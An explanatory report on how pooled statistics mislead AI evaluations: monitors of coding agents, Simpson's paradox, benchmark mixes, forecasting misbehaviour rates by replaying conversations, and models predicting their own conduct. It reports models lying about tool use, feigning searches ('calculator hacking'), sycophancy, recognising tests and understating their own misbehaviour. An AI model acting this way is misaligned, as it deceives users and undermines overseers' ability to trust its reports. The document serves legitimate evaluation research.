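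Adding tasks does not resolve this if they fall on the same line. Let w be the gap in failure rate between flagged and unflagged runs of the same task, and let d be how much both rates rise as x goes from 0 to 1. The slope of the line is w + d. Under Goodman's assumption, d is zero, so the whole slope comes from the monitor's ability to pick out bad runs. In an AI evaluation, this means assuming that tasks with more flags are no harder, which the experiments on early failure prediction make very doubtful.

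The assumption that group rates are constant can also fail for voters. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) discusses George Wallace's segregationist 1968 presidential campaign. In North Carolina, Wallace did best in counties with larger Black populations, so the fitted line suggests that Black voters were his strongest supporters. But in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black voters reported voting for him. The slope arose because white voters supported him more in counties where more Black people lived. Goodman himself warned against assuming constant rates.

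Sometimes the error is obvious because the estimate is impossible. The witness in Ohio estimated that 109.63% of Black voters in the district had chosen the Democrat, and 13 of the 23 estimates in King's table of that testimony exceed 100%. An estimate of 95% could be just as wrong, but a reader couldn't tell from the number alone.

### King's method and its critics

King's method combines the bounds with a statistical model. For each precinct, the totals restrict the two unknown rates to a line of possible pairs, and the bounds cut off any part of the line where either rate would be below 0% or above 100%. King assumes that the pairs for all precincts come from one bell-shaped distribution, truncated to the possible range. The method estimates that distribution from all the precincts and uses it to find the most plausible part of each precinct's line. It therefore gives estimates for every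 precinct that always fall between 0% and 100%.

King tested the method on data where the individual answers were known, including voter registration and literacy by race. The book contains more than 16,000 comparisons between estimates and the truth, whereas King found only 49 in the earlier literature. King concluded that the method works in practice but warned that no such method will be accurate every time.

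David Freedman and colleagues disagreed in a 1998 review. On their test data, King's method gave estimates that were far from the truth and similar to those from ecological regression, and its diagnostic checks were unreliable. A much simpler *neighbourhood model* was more accurate. It assumes that everyone in an area behaves alike, whatever their group, so it is equivalent to a monitor that flags runs at random within each task.

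The underlying objection is that we cannot tell from totals which assumption is right. Kuriwaki and McCartan prove that King's basic model, like Goodman's, assumes that group rates are unrelated to group composition. Truncation improves the estimates but does not remove this source of bias. The neighbourhood model replaces this assumption with another strong one, which generally cannot be true of counties if it is true of precincts.

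Kuriwaki and McCartan also tested several methods on North Carolina's voter file, which records the race and party registration of 5.1 million people. In the file, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method estimated a gap of 72 points because Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more Democratic than those elsewhere, and these precincts had the most influence on the fit. Ballot records from 63 congressional districts showed a similar bias. The methods tended to underestimate how many people split their vote between parties, because loyal voters were concentrated in one-sided precincts.

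In both tests, the methods exaggerated the link between group and behaviour. An evaluator using them to estimate a monitor's hits should expect the same error whenever the monitor flags more runs on harder tasks. Such an estimate may still have some value, since the 72-point gap has the right sign and Kuriwaki and McCartan could not think of an omitted variable strong enough to eliminate it.

One remedy is to compare only similar units. When Kuriwaki and McCartan adjusted for factors including education, income, age and distance from a city, the error in the gap fell by six points. An evaluator could likewise compare tasks of similar difficulty, measured by other agents' results. But if the flags closely follow difficulty, these tasks will also have similar shares of flags, leaving almost no variation to fit a line to.

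Other researchers weaken the assumption instead. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* (2018) argues that regression can test for aggregation bias if the group rates vary randomly between areas, although that condition is also an assumption. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) requires assuming only the direction of certain associations. For a monitor, it may be reasonable to assume that tasks with more flags are harder. In the example, d would then be positive and w, the advantage of flagged runs, would be less than 0.8, which sets an upper limit on the monitor's skill but doesn't show that it has any.

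### Redrawing the categories

The choice of groups can also determine whether averages agree. In this invented example, a predictor forecasts how often a model will fail on each of six prompts:

| Prompt | Predicted failure rate | Observed failure rate | Topic | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | Law | Short answer |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | Law | Essay |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | Medicine | Multiple choice |
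| 4 | 60% | 40% | Medicine | Multiple choice |
| 5 | 70% | 90% | Programming | Short answer |
| 6 | 90% | 70% | Programming | Essay |

Every forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points, and the correlation across prompts is 0.71. Averaging by topic gives identical predicted and observed rates of 20%, 50% and 80%, so the correlation is 1. Averaging by format gives predicted rates of 40% for short answers, 50% for multiple choice and 60% for essays, but observed rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, so the correlation is −1.

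Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Both groupings have three categories of two prompts, so only the boundaries differ. An evaluator who chooses categories after seeing the results could make a predictor look much better than it is. Even if nobody does this deliberately, agreement by topic is not evidence of agreement by format.

### Berkeley admissions and Simpson's paradox

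In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the 4,321 women, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. The figures for the six largest departments appear in the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
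|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| Total | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Men's overall admission rate was 15 percentage points higher, but women had the higher rate in four of the six departments. About half of the men, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. If men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions, women would have been ahead by 43% to 39%, according to a calculation on the University of Pennsylvania page.

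This is not a strict case of Simpson's paradox, in which every group must contradict the total, because men had the higher admission rate in departments C and E. The other four departments on their own are a strict case. Women had the higher rate in each, but the four together admitted about 47% of men and 31% of women.

It is tempting to conclude that the more detailed table is always the right one. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, argues that the numbers alone cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what caused what. Suppose two agents have these results:

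| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 18 of 20 solved (90%) | 40 of 80 solved (50%) | 58 of 100 |
| Agent B | 64 of 80 solved (80%) | 8 of 20 solved (40%) | 72 of 100 |

If Group 1 contains easy tasks, Group 2 contains hard ones, and Agent A received mostly hard tasks, then Agent A is better, and its total is lower only because its tasks were harder. But if both agents attempted the same 100 tasks, and the groups are short runs and long runs, then Agent B is better because it solved 14 more tasks. Agent A's tendency to turn tasks into long runs is part of its performance, and comparing runs of equal length would hide its effect on the total.

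The Berkeley data raise the same issue. To find out whether admissions committees favoured men, a researcher should compare applicants within departments. But holding the department fixed would be a mistake in a study of why fewer women reached graduate school, because it would leave out whatever led women to apply to crowded departments.

### Reversed rankings and inflated agreement

On a standard benchmark, every system answers the same questions, so each category has the same weight for all systems. A system that is more accurate in every category must therefore be more accurate overall. When systems face different mixes of cases, as when users choose which chatbot to ask, a system can be more accurate in every category but less accurate overall.

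They can also occur on identical data if the metric isn't a simple average. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) points out that a model can have the better average score per sample but do worse when the same metric is calculated over the whole dataset. Precision, the share of a monitor's alarms that are correct, is one such metric. Suppose the figures for Agents A and B were counts of correct alarms by two monitors watching the same runs. Monitor A would be more precise in both groups but less precise overall. This can happen because each monitor decides how many alarms to raise, so the groups have different weights in the two totals.

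A change in the mix of questions can also reorder systems without any paradox. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly drew 1,000-question tests using four ways of choosing questions, two of which copied the mix of existing evaluations. The mix changed scores and sometimes changed which of two models was ahead. This can happen only if each model is better at some of the questions. A buyer whose needs differ from the benchmark designers' can therefore reasonably choose the lower-ranked model, but would have to see results by category to know that.

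Two systems with the same average can also have different weaknesses. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compared fake news detectors across several subjects. On one Chinese dataset, two detectors had overall accuracies of 91.58% and 91.63%, but 86.96% and 89.66% on their worst subjects. A third detector averaged 88.65%, with 97.37% on military stories and 75.00% on science.

In AI evaluations, pooling exaggerates a weak or absent relationship, as it did for the early monitors of coding agents, more often than it reverses one. A reversal occurs only if the predictor is systematically wrong about the order of runs within each task, which is unusual for a predictor trained on real outcomes. Pooling can exaggerate a relationship as long as tasks differ in difficulty and the predictor's scores reflect that difference.

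### Stable accuracy and changing answers

Totals can also hide changes in a single model's behaviour. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested whether irrelevant text affects language models' answers. They generated ten 10,000-token passages of made-up words and placed them before questions from four benchmarks. Each model answered every question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, twice for each passage.

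For each question, the team calculated how much the model's success rate changed. The average of these changes is the change in overall accuracy, in which gains and losses cancel. The average size of the changes, ignoring direction, measures the model's *instability*. The team also calculated the average loss on the tenth of questions where the success rate fell most. Success rates based on 20 answers fluctuate by chance, so the team estimated how large both measures would be if the text had no effect, and subtracted those estimates. The table gives some results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

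| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability (points) | Loss on worst-hit tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change, but its success rate fell by about 20 points on the worst-hit questions and rose on others. These changes can't be worked out from overall accuracy, which only sets bounds on how many answers changed. If a model answers each question once with the extra text and once without it, and is right 78% of the time in both conditions, anywhere from 0% to 44% of its answers may have switched between right and wrong.

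Changes that cancel out don't matter to someone choosing a model for its average accuracy, but they do matter to a user who relies on one answer in the middle of a long document, because a gain on somebody else's question doesn't make up for a loss on theirs. Removing a few fragile questions from the benchmark would not solve this, since different models changed on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. A model's uncertainty about a question modestly predicted how much its success rate would change, but barely predicted whether the rate would rise or fall.

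These models ran with reasoning turned off. When Zhang, Koyejo and Yang prompted GPT-4.1 to work step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and its loss on the worst-hit tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4. Extra reasoning also reduced the problem for other models, but did not eliminate it.

### When better models do worse on most images

Models that are more accurate on data like their training data are usually also more accurate on data from other sources. Researchers have often inferred from this correlation that models rarely depend on cues that work only in the original setting, such as the background of a photograph. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, tested whether the correlation holds throughout the new data.

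The largest effect involved 1,800 models trained on several collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an image showed any abnormality. Their accuracy on new images from those collections had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on a collection from another source. The team then used an optimisation method to search the other collection for images on which this correlation was as low as possible. It found 55,000 images, 77% of the collection, on which the correlation was −0.60. Models that were more accurate on new images from the training collections therefore tended to be less accurate on these 55,000. Their advantage on the remaining 23% was large enough to make the overall correlation strongly positive.

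A search for a negative correlation might succeed by chance, so the team measured the correlation on models that it had not used in the search. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets of images. It was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The negative correlation weakened but did not disappear when the team used different families of models for the search and the test.

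The effect was much smaller elsewhere. For recognising objects in sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of mixing different examples, but changed this to "can be" in the published abstract. Vision-language models, which were not trained specifically for these tasks, still showed a positive correlation on the selected images. The team does not consider this proof of robustness, because both sets of images may have been equally new, or equally familiar, to those models.

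A model with higher accuracy on familiar data should still do better on average at a hospital whose patients resemble the whole collection, but worse at one whose patients resemble the 77%. The second hospital could not learn this from the correlation of 0.86.

### What an evaluation should publish

Totals are enough for some safety questions. If only 3 of 1,000 runs caused harm, a monitor cannot have missed more than 3 harmful runs, and an evaluator can report this limit without making any assumptions. But showing that the monitor caught those 3 runs requires evidence about the runs themselves.

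If a monitor gives yes-or-no warnings, readers need only the number of hits on each task to complete the table. Together with the numbers of runs, warnings and failures, it determines how many failures the monitor missed and how many warnings were false. A developer can publish the number of hits without revealing the test questions. If the monitor gives scores instead, readers need the score and outcome of each run, or at least a measure of agreement within each task.

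Full records let readers answer questions the evaluator did not anticipate. Readers can regroup results by format instead of topic, weight categories to match their own work, or compare a model's answers to the same question before and after an update. For that last comparison, the evaluator has to keep the same identifier for each question, because readers who cannot match two complete lists of results can compare only their totals.

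When full records are too sensitive or expensive to release, a small random sample can still distinguish between very different explanations of the same totals. In the ecological regression example, the totals fitted both a monitor whose warnings were right 90% of the time and one whose warnings were right half of the time. Checking 20 randomly chosen flagged runs would turn up about 18 failures in the first case and 10 in the second. An evaluator who decided in advance to accept the 90% figure only if at least 15 of those runs had failed would choose the wrong explanation about 2% of the time or less. Measuring how well the monitor separates failures from successes within the same task would take a larger sample, with both flagged and unflagged runs from each task.

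## Do predicted rates say more than which categories are common?

A company preparing to release a chatbot often needs only rates, such as how often the new model will lie about its work or help with a crime. But close agreement between predicted and observed rates may not show foresight. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and the common ones tend to stay common from one model to the next, so reusing the old model's rates as predictions would give a high correlation.

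Early-failure monitors for coding agents had a similar weakness, because most of their apparent skill came from separating hard tasks from easy ones. In a forecast of rates, categories take the place of tasks, and successive models take the place of repeated runs of a task. The developer already knows roughly which categories are common, and needs to know what the new model will change.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

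In Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a team at OpenAI describes how it forecasts misbehaviour before a release:

1. The team draws a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model. It removes identifying information and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
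3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the team's list.
4. For each kind on the list, a language model with a fixed grading prompt labels every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders label real replies from the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

Developers' usual safety tests consist largely of prompts chosen to be difficult, so the failure rate on them doesn't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Models can also often detect when they are being tested. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled nearly all of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

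The study uses about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

The 20 categories and three forecast releases give 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates. The correlation between predicted and actual rates is 0.91 on a log scale, where the step from 1 to 10 counts as much as the step from 10 to 100. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

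A correlation of 0.91 is easier to reach when rates vary widely, and the 20 rates in GPT-5.4's real conversations ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. Forecasts that randomly doubled or halved each of those rates would also have a correlation of about 0.91.

The graders can also raise the agreement, because the same graders are used to measure both the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 10 of every 100,000 harmless replies, and the true rate of misbehaviour is 2 per 100,000. The forecast and the outcome would both come to about 12 per 100,000, even though most of the flags were false. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but acknowledge that the measurements may be imperfect.

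### The same rate as last time

The simplest alternative forecast is that each rate will stay the same as under the previous model. Williams and colleagues do not report this forecast's correlation with the actual rates, but they publish enough figures to calculate it for nine categories of disallowed content, such as hate, harassment and self-harm, across three releases (27 cases). The figures in this table are this report's own calculations from those published rates.

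| Agreement with the actual rates in 27 cases | Same as last time | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on a log scale | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| The same, without extremism | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Cases in which this forecast was closer | 9 | 18 |
| Median error | factor of 1.47 | factor of 1.55 |
| Largest error | factor of 18 | factor of 4 |

Someone who runs no simulation can therefore get most of the correlation. Simulation was still closer in two thirds of the cases and avoided the worst errors. But its advantage in correlation comes largely from extremism, the rarest category, where a few flagged replies can multiply the rate.

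About 92% of the variance in the actual log rates lies between the nine categories, and the correlation between the categories' average simulated and actual rates is 0.98. Within categories, across the three releases, the correlation is −0.05. With so few releases, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.4, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible.

In the hate category, the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were 20, 28 and 25 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rates were 38, 18 and 39. GPT-5.2 had the highest forecast but the lowest actual rate.

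### Predicting the change instead of the level

The simulations look much better as forecasts of change. The published figures include simulated rates for each outgoing model and its successor, and errors that scale both simulated rates equally cancel when one is divided by the other. For hate, the simulations predicted the correct direction of change all three times. The simulated rate rose from 12 to 20 with GPT-5.1, fell from 38 to 28 with GPT-5.2, and rose from 14 to 25 with GPT-5.4.

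Across the 27 cases, the simulated and actual changes correlate at about 0.60 on the log scale, or 0.54 without extremism (also calculated for this report). The "same as last time" baseline always predicts no change, so this correlation reflects information that the old rates don't contain. It is the study's best evidence that simulation has some power to predict changes.

Williams and colleagues test how well simulation predicts whether rates of misbehaviour will rise or fall. Their baseline is OpenAI's *Challenging Prompts*, a collection of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. If a new model fails on more of them than the old one did, the baseline predicts that misbehaviour will increase. Thirteen of the 27 actual rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%).

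Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero. The paper counts these ties as wrong. Without extremism, simulation scores 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts scores 7 of 10. Still, Challenging Prompts never got the direction of a large change right when simulation got it wrong.

A developer cannot use the 92% as it stands, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot. Selecting cases by the size of the actual change also makes "same as last time" look bad automatically, since the error of that forecast is the change itself. A fairer way is to select by the size of the *simulated* change, which the developer does know in advance:

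| Simulated change | Cases | Right direction | Closer than last time's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 or more | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Smaller | 15 | 10 | 9 |

In this original calculation from the same 27 cases, a large simulated change was a fairly good warning, but a sample of 12 is too small to establish precisely how good.

OpenAI has since used simulation to compare two models directly. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's own staff, run to forecast how models would misbehave in that work. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier results support the method best for questions of this kind, about whether one model is safer than another.

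### The preregistered test

Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that simulation would predict the 20 rates better than GPT-5.2's rates would. They compared the two forecasts by log score. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If the two forecasts were equally good, a result at least this favourable to simulation would occur 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so the data did not support the hypothesis.

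The correlations are nearly tied as well. Over the 20 categories, they come to 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates, by an original calculation from the published figures. A few of the rates, per 100,000 replies, show how differently the two forecasts behaved:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
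| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Simulation was impressive at predicting lying about tools, which became three times as common. Its worst forecast, 21 times too low, was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Leaving out calculator hacking raises simulation's correlation to 0.95, against 0.88 for the old rates.

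The log score gives common behaviours far more weight than rare ones. The simulated rate was too low by a factor of 2.5 for made-up facts and 3.5 for extremism, but the penalty for made-up facts was about 40 times as large because they were 70 times as common. Made-up facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking together account for about four fifths of the total absolute score differences between the two forecasts. Without made-up facts, simulation would have had the better average score.

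The team says it wants to avoid forecasts that are wrong by a large factor, but this weighting doesn't reflect that goal or how serious each behaviour is. A developer could reasonably worry more about a threefold rise in extremist content than about a small rise in made-up facts. A different weighting might have favoured simulation, which missed the rise in extremist content by less than "same as last time" did. The registered test is still the fairest single comparison, because the team chose the score before it saw the outcomes.

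The forecasts themselves changed after registration. The team filed its first set on 6 March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already public by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, the team found two mistakes in the baselines. One was in the code for Challenging Prompts. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made "same as last time" look much worse than it was. Williams and colleagues report the comparison with last time's rates at each stage:

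| Stage | Categories won by simulation | Simulation's average score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | 11 of 20 | worse | 0.64 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | 12 of 20 | better | 0.20 |
| After correcting the baselines | 11 of 20 | worse | 0.66 |

None of the three versions supports the hypothesis, so the amendments did not decide the result. They matter more for the comparison with Challenging Prompts, where Simulation won 8 of 9 categories (p = 0.006) before the corrections and 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) afterwards. The team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so it says this last result should not count as confirmatory.

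### Little change and an imperfect replay

Williams and colleagues give two reasons why the old rates were so hard to beat. In many categories, GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2. Simulation also has its own biases, which hurt its accuracy most when the true rate has barely changed. Simulation was closer to the true rate than the old rate was in only 3 of the 9 categories that changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but in 8 of the 11 that changed more. As with the 92%, part of this contrast comes from selecting categories by how much they actually changed.

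To find the source of the biases, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the users' messages and the model were the same as in the real conversations, a perfect replay should have reproduced the real rates, but most of the largest errors remained. The team estimates that a perfect replay would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. It suspects the errors arose mainly because the simulated replies came from different software than the real ones, a problem it has since fixed.

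If that is right, later forecasts should beat the old rates more clearly. The same team has had some success with a harder case, coding agents whose replies depend on files and tools, by using another language model to imitate the tools. A third model was shown the real and simulated continuations of the same task and asked to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original run, the code and past tool responses. But a realistic replay doesn't guarantee accurate rates, and the registered test has not been repeated with the improved software.

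"Last time's rate" also depends on which weeks are counted. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Changes to the instructions that ChatGPT gives its models may explain some of this variation. Forecasting from only the latest weeks might therefore work better than averaging over the whole period, and the team thinks its simulations would also benefit from more recent conversations.

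Much older conversations are still quite useful for predicting rates of misbehaviour. When the team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still fairly close for data that outside researchers can use. But the replays identified which of two models would misbehave less only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI found that accuracy fell most where present-day use differs most from WildChat, especially for technical and agentic misbehaviour.

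For now, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use adversarial tests for those risks.

### Asking a model about itself

A much easier way to predict a model's behaviour is to ask it. Blandfort and Pawar (*Strangers to Themselves*, 2026) tested this with twelve models from six companies, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. They used nine evaluations of behaviour such as bias, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. Each evaluation has several *conditions*. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is a school or university subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects.

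For each model and evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, then averaged the results. Correctly predicting that one evaluation produces more failures than another therefore doesn't raise a model's score. A model could still score well by predicting which conditions produce more failures in every model, so they compared each self-prediction with controls that contain no self-knowledge.

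| Information given | Who predicts, and about whom | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | A different model, about the first | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
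| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Nobody; the rates are averaged | 0.53 |

A generic version of the question gives models the same information but asks them to predict the behavior of "capable AI agents in general" instead of their own. If models had useful knowledge of their own habits, their predictions should be worse in this version. With the exact test questions, the generic predictions were slightly better, by 0.03, with a 95% interval from 0.10 better to 0.03 worse.

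A different model reading the same record lacks any private access the first model might have to its own workings. This second model was Claude Sonnet 4 in every case, so part of its lead over the smaller models may come from being a better forecaster. But models did no better with their own record than with another model's, which also suggests that private access did not help them.

A further test predicts a model's behaviour from other models' answers about themselves, so the model itself contributes nothing. These answers had a correlation of 0.35 with the model's behaviour, but they were averaged across several models, which reduces noise. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These had a correlation of 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

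The last control averages how often the *other* models misbehaved in each condition, without using any questions. Its correlation of 0.53 is more than twice that of the best self-prediction. Like "same as last time", it relies on a new model behaving like models already measured. But it needs real measurements in the same conditions, which a developer may not have for a new situation.

Self-prediction could fail because models hardly differ. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation was specific to a model. They divided the correlation between each model's rates and the other models' average by the *noise ceiling* (the highest correlation that measurement noise allows), squared the result, and subtracted it from 1. The model-specific share was about 4% for a test of knowledge, where the same subjects are hard for all models, but up to 97%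 for tests of whether agents follow company policy.

On the two sets of policy tests, when models were given the exact questions, their answers about themselves had correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 with their actual behavior, compared with −0.09 and 0.02 for their answers about agents in general. This difference is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior about as well or better, at 0.24 and 0.21. The agents also saw only how each task began, so the low correlations may partly reflect how hard it is to foresee a long interaction.

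The average also hides a large difference in the other direction. On PropensityBench, which tests for misuse, asking models about themselves gave 0.06, while asking about agents in general gave 0.43. Models tended to deny that they would ever do such things, so their forecasts about themselves varied too little to rank the conditions.

This denial also appears in the level of the predicted rates. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for agents in general. Correlations would not reveal a uniform bias of this kind. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

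Self-predictions contained a little information beyond other models' average behaviour. After allowing for that average, predictions based on the exact questions had a correlation of 0.12 with the measured rates (interval 0.05 to 0.20), mainly from the tests of discrimination and sycophancy. Some of this correlation could come from a better reading of the questions rather than self-knowledge, since the calculation includes anything that the other models' average misses.

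Newer and larger models were not clearly better at predicting themselves. Across four evaluations, the correlation with the exact questions was 0.36 for the most advanced models and 0.32 for the rest. Training a model on records of its own behaviour helped it predict the behaviour in those records, but the training also changed its behaviour, so its answers partly described the model as it was before training.

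Running the model in new scenarios did not predict behaviour better than asking about the exact questions either. When the researchers had a language model write scenarios similar to the real tests and measured behaviour in those, the average correlation was only 0.14. The exception was a test of whether agents would act against their employer, where the new scenarios reached 0.56, compared with 0.30 for other models' measured rates. A baseline that predicts better on average can therefore still be the wrong choice for a particular risk.

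### From rates to conversations

Blandfort and Pawar predict one rate for each condition, and Williams and colleagues predict one for each kind of misbehaviour. Neither study tests predictions of which individual conversations will go wrong.

OpenAI's replay of GPT-5.4 on its own conversations could provide the missing test, because each conversation has a real reply and a simulated reply to the same message. Suppose that 322 of 100,000 real replies contain made-up facts, and so do 322 of the simulated ones. As with a monitor's flags and failures, these totals don't show how many conversations have made-up facts in both replies. There would be about one if made-up facts were equally likely in every conversation, but there could be hundreds if certain requests reliably led the model to invent things.

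The size of the overlap would help a developer decide what to do about the problem. If there were hundreds of shared conversations, the developer could have a second model check the replies to risky requests. If there were only one, there would be no risky requests to pick out, and the developer would have to check every reply or change the model itself.

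## Language models that simulate people

Market researchers and social scientists have begun to ask language models questions they would otherwise ask people. Some give the model thousands of short profiles, such as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio who votes Republican, and collect its answers as a *silicon sample*. Others build *digital twins*, each of which simulates one real person using that person's interviews or survey answers. A pollster uses a silicon sample to learn about a population, and the sample can match the population's overall answers without matching those of any individual member.

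Suppose four people read a message about recycling and then rate their support for a new tax from 0 to 10. Four others rate their support without reading the message. A language model simulates all eight.

| | Read the message | Did not read it | Effect of the message | Correlation with real answers within each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2 | |
| Simulation | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2 | 1 |
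| Simulation, shuffled | 6, 8, 5, 7 | 4, 6, 3, 5 | 2 | 0 |

The last row contains the same simulated answers, shuffled among the people in each group. Shuffling preserves every average, the whole distribution of answers and the effect of the message, but it removes all information about which people within a group support the tax. The pooled correlation over all eight people is still 0.44. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses this shuffling argument to separate agreement on a population from agreement on its members.

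### Knowing the typical person

Psychologists met the same problem when they tried to find out who is a good judge of character. They would ask a judge to predict how several people had filled in a questionnaire, then add up the errors. In 1955, Lee Cronbach showed that the average squared error has four parts, each of which measures a different kind of knowledge:

- *Elevation* is how close the judge's overall average is to the real one.
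- *Differential elevation* is how well the judge knows which people give higher answers in general.
- *Stereotype accuracy* is how well the judge knows which questions get higher answers from people in general.
- *Differential accuracy* is how well the judge knows where a particular person departs from what the person's average and the question's average would suggest.

A judge who knows only how the typical person answers can look perceptive. In this invented example, three people answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

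| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Cleo | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Judge's prediction for everyone | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The predictions equal each question's average, so elevation and stereotype accuracy are perfect. Across the three questions, the predictions correlate at 1.00 with Ana's answers and 0.87 with Ben's and Cleo's. But on each question, the judge predicts the same answer for all three people, so its predictions can't show who will give the highest answer.

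Many studies of digital twins measure accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the length of the scale. The judge's average error is 0.67 points on a scale 6 points long, which gives an accuracy of 89%.

### Successes with whole samples

In 2023, Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon samples, which are simulated survey respondents, by giving GPT-3 the demographic profiles of real people who had answered American surveys. The simulated answers reproduced many patterns in the real data, including how different groups voted. Wang and colleagues cite later studies in which simulated averages resembled real ones, but the simulated answers varied too little or misrepresented subgroups.

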